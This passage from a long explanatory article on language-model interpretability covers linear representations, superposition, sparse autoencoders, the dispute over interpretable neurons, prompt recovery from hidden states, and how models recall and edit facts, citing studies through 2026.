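so that "he", for example, favours "king" over "queen" by the same factor as it favours "man" over "woman". Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences, and the rows of the co-occurrence table then satisfy king − queen ≈ man − woman. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the pattern from a model in which each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes and the attributes determine which words occur together. Its predictions agree well with statistics from Wikipedia.

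The analogies are less reliable than the famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that GloVe, another set of word vectors, solved 75% of an early analogy test but less than 30% of a larger one with more kinds of relation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If one direction turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman", models may represent many other properties as directions too. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularized in 2022, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish several versions, including a strong one that covers every feature a network uses and a weak one that covers only some. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a causal version, which concerns pairs of words that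 differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". It holds that the differences within such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can read the concept from a vector, and that adding a vector can change the concept in the output.

Much of the evidence for linear representation comes from probes, which can recover the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the internal vectors of Llama 2. An experiment with the board game Othello shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had learned only from records of moves. The probes were 62% to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, which could have been mistaken for evidence against linear representation, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

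Steering provides evidence that models use some of these directions. When Anthropic researchers increased the activity of a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, it began bringing up the bridge in its answers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a more controlled intervention on prompts of the form "In [year], there", which should continue with "was" for a past year and "will be" for a future one. In this study, researchers took the vector at the year's last token and replaced its component along one direction with the component from a prompt about another year. They found a direction for which this swap controlled the predicted tense from layer 4 to layer 22. They found no such direction in an untrained model or among randomly chosen directions in the trained one.

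Frequency in the training text seems to matter here too. Jack Merullo and colleagues looked for a linear map from the vector of a subject to the vector of a related object. They found one for relations whose pairs often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that frequency may not be the whole explanation. They also note that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's last layer, while probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, a mismatch that remains unexplained.

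### Circles and curves

No single direction can represent the months of the year, because December has to be next to January as well as at the other end of the list. Language models place the months on a circle instead. Karkada and colleagues derive this from a symmetry in text: how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The strongest patterns in a co-occurrence table with this property are a cosine and a sine, so month m gets the coordinates

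(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

apart from a scaling factor. With these coordinates, the dot product of two months is 0.87 if they are neighbours, 0 if they are three months apart and −1 if they are six months apart. Weaker patterns with higher frequencies add ripples. For historical years, which do not wrap around, the same mathematics gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

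The months' vectors still formed a circle when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Many other words vary with the season, and how often they appear with each month is enough to determine the months' order. A model can therefore learn how two words are related even if they never appear together in its training text.

Models can use such curves when they answer questions. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) used the vectors that Llama 2 7B computes for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 to fit a curve along which release date varies. Adding vectors that traced this curve moved the release dates the model gave towards a year Modell chose.

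Curved features contradict the strong version of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single line. They fit a looser version, because the circle of months lies in a flat plane. A linear probe can separate summer from winter in that plane, even though identifying the month takes two numbers.

### One hypothesis or several

Two papers from 2026 argue that the linear representation hypothesis contains more than one claim. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, which says that some features are represented linearly, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". They propose that a claim should name the model, layer, feature and test data, and state whether the model uses the feature or the feature can only be read from it.

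In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish four things that "feature" can mean: a displacement added to a vector, a set of probe weights that reads from it, one term in a sum of many overlapping features (the idea behind superposition), or a subspace with several dimensions. The first two respond differently to a change of units. If the first number in every internal vector becomes ten times as large, a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) have to become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. Displacements and probe weights are lists of the same length, so researchers easily treat one as the other. Yao and colleagues argue that the researchers' hypothesis may then change between one step of an analysis and the next.

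Distance has a similar problem. Suppose we take the table with the cat and the dog, multiply the second number of every output vector by 10, and divide the second number of h by 10. All dot products and probabilities stay the same. But the distance between "cat" and "dog" grows from 0.2 to 2, and "bank" goes from about ten times as far from "cat" as "dog" is to less than three times as far. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, states the general rule that any invertible linear change to the output vectors, with the matching inverse change to the context vectors, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A model's predictions therefore do not determine how close two tokens are, and a claim about closeness depends on the chosen measure.

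### Prompts are recoverable, most training text is not

A model's weights keep a lossy record of its training text, but the vectors it computes while processing a prompt preserve that prompt almost perfectly.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector in a standard transformer. For any two prompts, the distance between their vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a line has no area. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the vectors coincide, and the proof shows that gradient descent does not move them into it. A test of about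 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts found no two prompts with the same vector.

The same group also recovered prompts from their vectors. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so their program tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, then moves on to the second position. With GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. The program needs the vectors at every position in one layer. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the group leaves finding an efficient method to future work.

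A different search method does nearly as well. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, exactly recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. Most errors were common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions of the space, while the method recovered names and other content words almost perfectly. The crowding mainly made the search harder. Exact recovery was only 66.9% before the researchers let the search test more neighbouring tokens and take more steps.

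The proof assumes that the numbers in a vector are infinitely precise, but computers store them with limited precision. A final vector of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits each, as DeepSeek-V3 might use, has 114,688 bits, while specifying a token from its vocabulary takes about 17. There are more possible prompts of 7,000 tokens than possible vectors of this size, so some of those prompts must produce the same vector.

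The difference between prompts and weights has legal consequences. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model's weights contain no personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. This claim is doubtful for passages that models can reproduce word for word. Nikolaou and colleagues say the argument also does not cover the vectors computed from a user's prompt, which anyone with access to the model could turn back into text.

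If a prompt included Adam Kalai's birthday, the model's vectors would contain the date, but a date from the training text is available only if the weights kept it. Even when the vectors preserve the prompt, the model can answer wrongly because later layers can fail to use the information they receive. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, although its vectors almost certainly contained enough information to identify the whole word.

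### Close vectors and confused answers

A model should be prone to confuse two names with similar vectors, because to tell them apart, the final vector needs a strong component in the direction that separates them. Models' errors look consistent with this. *FactNet* (2026) sorted false answers to factual questions and found that 34% confused related entities with similar names and 28% substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth. *FactNet* did not test whether close vectors caused these errors.

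Questions about similar entities are harder for language models. *ALCUNA* (2023) gave models facts about invented entities, and the models of that time became more confused when an invented name differed from a real one by a single character than when it was random. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that newer models still have this problem. It asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models to pick out one of several very similar scientists from a description, and error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered questions about each relevant fact separately, so missing knowledge cannot explain all of them.

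Direct measurements of the vectors show a weaker relationship between separation and accuracy. Sakata and colleagues inserted the vector of an entity such as San Diego into a prompt that asked whether the vector meant San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time. It was more accurate for entities whose vectors were well separated from others, but the correlation was only about 0.18, so separation accounted for roughly 3% of the variation.

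*The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper pattern. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% for entities with fewer than 50 near neighbours to 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. But entities in crowded regions may simply be more obscure. The perfect score is also odd, because the same model answered only 19% of a PopQA sample correctly in Ruscio and Thompson's *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). The group with few neighbours was probably small or unusual.

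The angle between two ideas' vectors predicts some of a model's failures to combine them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors for a fact and for a language separately, then asked the model for the fact in that language. Errors were more common when the angle between the two vectors was small. They found the same pattern in small models they trained from scratch, though it is still a correlation.

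Ruscio and Thompson edited the final vector at the output step in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions for which a wrong token had the highest score. Raising the vector's component along the right token's direction to the level typical of the model's correct answers put that token first in 83% to 92% of cases. Reducing the leading wrong token's support to its typical level put the right token first in only 3% to 8%. The right answer therefore mostly lacked support, rather than losing to one close rival, though an edit at the last step cannot show why. Even with the first edit, only 30% to 38% of the full answers were correct, partly because different names can begin with the same token, as San Diego and San Francisco do.

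*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for people are ordered by birth year, with compressed spacing. Wrong years might therefore tend to fall near the right one, but the measurement does not test this. The closeness of date vectors may help explain why all of DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday were dates, but not why it guessed those particular dates.

A statement is not more likely to be true because its vector is close to that of a true statement. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) observes that when a false answer keeps the sentence pattern of a true one and changes only a name or a value, the shared pattern accounts for most of the embedding. The whole-sentence vectors for "She was born on 15 June" and "She was born on 3 October" are almost the same, even if only one of the sentences is true.

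## How a vector space can hold more concepts than it has dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, language models represent concepts as directions in a vector space and fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. The vectors in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but the model can write about far more people, places and subjects than that. The overlap causes interference, in which concepts present in the text slightly change the values the model reads for other concepts. Enough interference could in principle make a model write something false.

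### Nearly perpendicular directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.71 in a plane and about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. It is so small in 4,096 dimensions because it is a sum of 4,096 small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel.

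Suppose a model gives each feature a random direction of length 1, and represents a text by adding up the directions of its active features. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. If only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and every other reading is about 0.016 above or below 0. With 100 active features, each reading includes about 100 of these small errors. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel and add up to about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which is small enough that active features, with readings near 1, still stand out.

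But if the model stores a million features and 100 are active, about 700 of the absent ones will exceed 0.5 by chance. With 20 active features, the noise falls to 0.07 and practically no absent feature reaches 0.5. How much a vector can hold therefore depends heavily on sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once.

Training can also arrange directions better than chance does. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimated how many directions fit in Llama 2 7B, using the cosines between its token embeddings. Guha took 0.0645, two standard deviations above the average cosine, as the limit on overlap between unrelated directions in the model. At that limit, a formula for random vectors allows only about 277 directions. Guha also used an optimizer to push vectors apart, and a formula fitted to the results allows about 40 million.

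This contrast overstates the benefit of training, because the figure of 277 applies only if no pair exceeds the limit, and only about one in 27,000 pairs of random directions in this space would. The figure of 40 million is also extrapolated from experiments with at most 32,000 vectors, and it is extremely sensitive to the chosen limit. Guha presents it as an estimate of how many directions the space could hold, not how many features the model has learned.

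### What small networks do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training makes networks use this room. Their inputs were artificial lists of numbers, one per feature. Each number was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise fell anywhere between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze each list, x, into a shorter list, h, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

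x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimized the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features that the researchers had marked as important.

The simplest case has two features and one number to store them in. With W = (1, −1), the features point in opposite directions. An input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The second line turns this into (0.8, −0.8) and then, after ReLU, into (0.8, 0), which is the original input. But an input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and comes back as (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong.

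If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, this arrangement fails in only 1% of cases, whereas ignoring one feature would cause an error in 10%. When both features are active most of the time, they collide often and sharing no longer helps. Without the ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain, and networks without one never stored more features than they had dimensions.

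Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When all features were usually active, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so each active feature produced false positive readings on two others. A negative offset can remove these readings if they are small. In further experiments, networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared dimension, and giving it its own dimension.

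The less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones followed only as sparsity increased. If language models behave similarly, features that rarely help to predict text should have the most interference. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the tidy geometric shapes were partly specific to their setup.

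### How many features a given width allows

Two theoretical papers from 2026 address this question, one for the worst case and one for typical inputs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate storing a feature as a direction from being able to read it with a single dot product. Suppose a model stores m features, of which at most k are active, and every reading has to be within ε of the true value. In the worst case all k overlaps have the same sign and add up, so each has to be smaller than ε/k. The largest overlap among m well-spread directions is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this below ε/k gives

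d > k² log m / ε²

apart from a constant factor. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer linear scheme does much better. A non-linear method, which searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the whole vector, needs far fewer dimensions. One neuron cannot carry out such a search, and Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear reading barely helps.

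In typical cases the overlaps partly cancel, as in the example with 100 active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that for randomly chosen directions and any one set of active features, without other noise,

d ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2m / δ)

is enough to keep every reading within ε, except with probability δ. For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 20 active features need about 3,060 dimensions and 100 need about 15,300. Llama 2 7B's width lies between the two.

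| Way of reading features | What it guarantees | Dimensions needed grow with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-linear search | Works for every combination of k features | k log(m/k) |
| One dot product per feature | Works for every combination of k features | about k² log m |
| One dot product per feature | Very probably works for a given combination | k log m |

In all three cases the required width depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so a modest increase in width makes room for many more features. But a combination of features that happens to overlap badly can still produce wrong readings, even in a model that handles nearly all other text well.

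Computing with features is harder than storing them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarizes earlier constructions that compute logical combinations of features while the features overlap. One handles about d^1.5 features at each step, or roughly 260,000 for a width d of 4,096. Another handles nearly d², or roughly 17 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both counts grow much more slowly with width than the number of features a vector can store.

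### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model's features overlap, its individual neurons may look meaningless. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. To find more meaningful units, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of a few features.

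The autoencoder's encoder turns a vector x from the model into a long list of feature activations, f. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are learned directions of length 1, W_e is a learned matrix, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its strength, λ.

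The autoencoder could build the vector (3, 4) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. Using the single direction (0.6, 0.8) instead requires an activation of only 5, so the penalty is smaller. If vectors like (3, 4) keep occurring, training will therefore tend to produce a separate direction for them.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They judged its typical feature to be interpretable, and found several features that had a specific function but matched no single neuron. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge direction used for steering.

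The millions of features are weak evidence of superposition by themselves, because the researcher decides how many features an autoencoder has, though Guha treats them as direct evidence since they far exceed the model's width. Bricken and colleagues extracted anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features from the same 512 neurons. Interventions that show the model using a particular feature are stronger evidence.

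Sparse autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much by considering a model in which an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real vector at one layer. Such a model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024 and depends on extrapolated scaling curves, but it shows why a seemingly small rise in prediction loss can matter.

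The features can mislead too. A single feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a larger one, so there is no obvious right number of features. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one already covers the case. For example, a "city" feature might not activate on "Paris" because the "Paris" feature already includes the information that it is a city. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. Methods trained on labelled examples also often outperform sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. Vompa adds that a standard encoder reads features almost linearly, so it could miss features that a model recovers through several non-linear steps.

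### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence for superposition, and that much of this effort rested on that mistake. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for storage. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination back out. When Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

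Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures of jobs to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new jobs from its first one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

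These figures are far higher than those from 2023. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, the tools, and the standard for what counts as one job have all changed. Someone who sees only the finished "iy" neuron might reasonably say it has two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

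A neuron can mix unrelated concepts without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a small calculation. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although no directions overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also cites earlier work in which mixed neurons arose by accident, in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

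*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, came out in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that, like DeepSeek-V3, sends each token through only a few experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text makes this a fairly easy test. Simulating a neuron's activation token by token was harder, and when the simulated values replaced a deleted neuron, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

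*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published later that month, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Tigges and colleagues had tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which keeps 7.8% of its active neurons by their rule. That share rises to about 18% if one counts the shared expert, which processes every token and which they had left intact.

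This reply weakens the idea that a few neurons explain a large model's output, but it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had exactly one function. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim. Another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), objects that how interpretable a network looks depends on the text used to test it. This matters because researchers most need explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly on unusual text.

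In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for studying neurons. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needed to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the most influential neurons and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost fully, and setting those 200 to their averages instead nearly removed it. Sets of sparse-autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed, which made the sets about 100 times larger. However, the verb test used simple sentence templates, and a small circuit can still contain neurons with several roles. Shone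 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

Distinguishing neurons from the residual stream resolves part of the disagreement. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 5,376 numbers. Even if every neuron has one clear function, these vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Cammarata's evidence challenges the claim that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that directions overlap in the residual stream.

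### The move away from full decomposition

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularize superposition and sparse autoencoders, announced a change of priorities during this dispute. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring has to examine internal vectors directly, and the team increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

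One newer tool translates a vector into text without first splitting it into features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions helped diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, though training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them valuable.

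### Whether interference causes factual errors

Interference could cause a factual error by raising the reading of an absent feature until later layers respond as if it were present, or by lowering the reading of a present feature until later layers fail to detect it. For example, when a question is about one scientist, the other active features might together resemble the feature for a different scientist. Vompa's mathematics describes both failures, but the experiments measure how well features can be recovered from vectors, not whether a model's answers are true. Elhage and colleagues likewise measured how well small networks rebuilt lists of numbers.

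The closest evidence from language models comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that models more often fail to combine a fact with a language when the two have similar vectors. Interference would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of training examples for some combinations. Interference is therefore a plausible cause of factual errors, but these studies do not show that it causes them.

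Cammarata's account suggests another way that limited capacity could cause errors. Image networks with fewer neurons learned coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. A language model that did the same with people would confuse similar people. This fits *FactNet*'s finding that a third of false answers confused related entities with similar names. But interference could also explain that finding, because related entities may have overlapping directions.

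To test directly whether interference causes errors, a researcher would start with questions that a model answers wrongly even though a probe can read the right answer from its vectors. The researcher would subtract the other active features' contribution to the relevant reading, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the answer became correct. A control would subtract equally large amounts in random directions. This would probably not correct a wrong answer about Adam Kalai's birthday, because removing interference cannot restore a date that the weights never stored.

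## How a model recalls a fact, step by step

Peru's capital, unlike Adam Kalai's birthday, appears so often in training text that nearly any model names it correctly. Researchers have worked out much of what happens between the prompt and the word "Lima", mostly by changing the model's computation partway through. Their results also help explain why models sometimes fail to produce facts that their weights contain.

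### From "Peru" to "Lima"

Given the prompt "Peru's capital is the city of", the model has to predict "Lima" at the last position, where the embedding is that of "of" and contains nothing about Peru. In the models researchers have studied most closely, recalling the fact takes roughly three partly overlapping steps.

1. Early and middle MLP layers add attributes of Peru to the vector at "Peru", such as its language, its continent and its capital. They add many at once because attention heads at "Peru" can read only earlier positions, and nothing there indicates which attribute the sentence will ask for.
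2. Attention heads copy the relation, "capital", to the last position.
3. Later attention heads at the last position read the enriched vector at "Peru" and copy over attributes, including the capital. Later MLP layers raise the score of "Lima" further.

The output matrix then converts the final vector into probabilities, and "Lima" gets the highest. If the prompt is "The capital of Peru is", the relation comes before the subject, so heads at "Peru" can already read it and the first two steps are harder to separate.

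### MLP layers as key-value memories

The first step relies on MLP layers working as a kind of memory. Leaving out some learned offsets, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

with one term for each neuron. Here x is the vector that enters the layer, kᵢ is the neuron's key (its input weights), vᵢ is its value (the fixed vector it adds), and f is a non-linear function such as ReLU. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers.

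Suppose a layer has three neurons. The first key matches South American countries, the second matches Peru, and the third matches chemical elements. At "Peru", the keys' dot products with x are 3, 5 and −2. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the layer adds 3v₁ + 5v₂. If v₁ points towards "Spanish" and v₂ towards "Lima", the vector at "Peru" now contains both.

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), where "feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer. They noted that the formula is almost the same as the one for neural memory, an older design. Neural memory uses softmax to make the strengths of all its memories sum to 1, while an MLP layer has no such limit, so any number of its memories can contribute at full strength.

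"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined what these memories contain in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers picked ten keys at random from each layer, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked annotators to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one for every key. In lower layers the texts tended to share wording, such as the same last word, and in upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television series.

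The values were less clear. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output matrix to see which token scored highest, then checked whether that token came next in the text that activated the key most. It almost never did in the lower layers, and did up to about 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. A layer's top prediction also usually differed from the top prediction of every memory in it. The layer's output combines the contributions of many neurons, so even in this early study a fact did not seem to be stored in one place.

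Findings from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fit the part about keys. Tigges and colleagues found that its neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values. At any one token, a few strong matches therefore produce most of the neurons' effect.

### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that matter in recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly continued with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal vector to its original value, and computed

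effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_noisy(Seattle)

Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of MLP layers around that point brought back 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. A second group of influential vectors was at the last position in late layers, where any model has to form its answer.

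Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up a fact when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The experiment supports this, but adding noise to the name also removes information about which subject the prompt is about. So restoring a vector at "Needle" may partly restore the subject's identity, which other parts of the model then use to look up the fact.

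Geva and other colleagues traced the remaining steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They took facts that the models could recall correctly and blocked the last position from receiving information from chosen earlier positions across a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking the relation words disrupted recall most in earlier layers, and blocking the subject did so in later ones. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

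They also translated the vector at the subject's last token into words at each layer, and counted how many of the top 50 words were related to the subject. The number rose over the layers, but it collapsed when they switched off the early MLP layers. This is the main evidence that the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject before most of them are needed.

Many of the attention heads that fetched an attribute also stored associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which complicates the idea that MLP layers hold the facts and attention only moves them. For example, a head can copy the information that identifies a vector as Peru and, in the process, convert that information into a signal that makes "Lima" a more likely output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* still describes factual knowledge as located "primarily in MLP layers",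 which is fair only if "primarily" allows for such heads.

### Whether finding a fact helps to edit it

Meng and colleagues used their findings to change facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as the memory. The key, k, is now the layer's whole list of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name. The editor chooses a new output vector, v, that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces W with

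W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

This simplified version produces the desired output for the edited subject, since W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. If another subject has a key k′ at right angles to k, then kᵀk′ = 0 and W′k′ = Wk′, so its output does not change. The full method also uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce the effect on keys that overlap with k. Meng and colleagues used such an edit to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit.

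In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME's success confirms that facts are stored where causal tracing finds them. For several hundred facts in GPT-J, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and compared it with how well editing the fact at that layer worked. If tracing locates the fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

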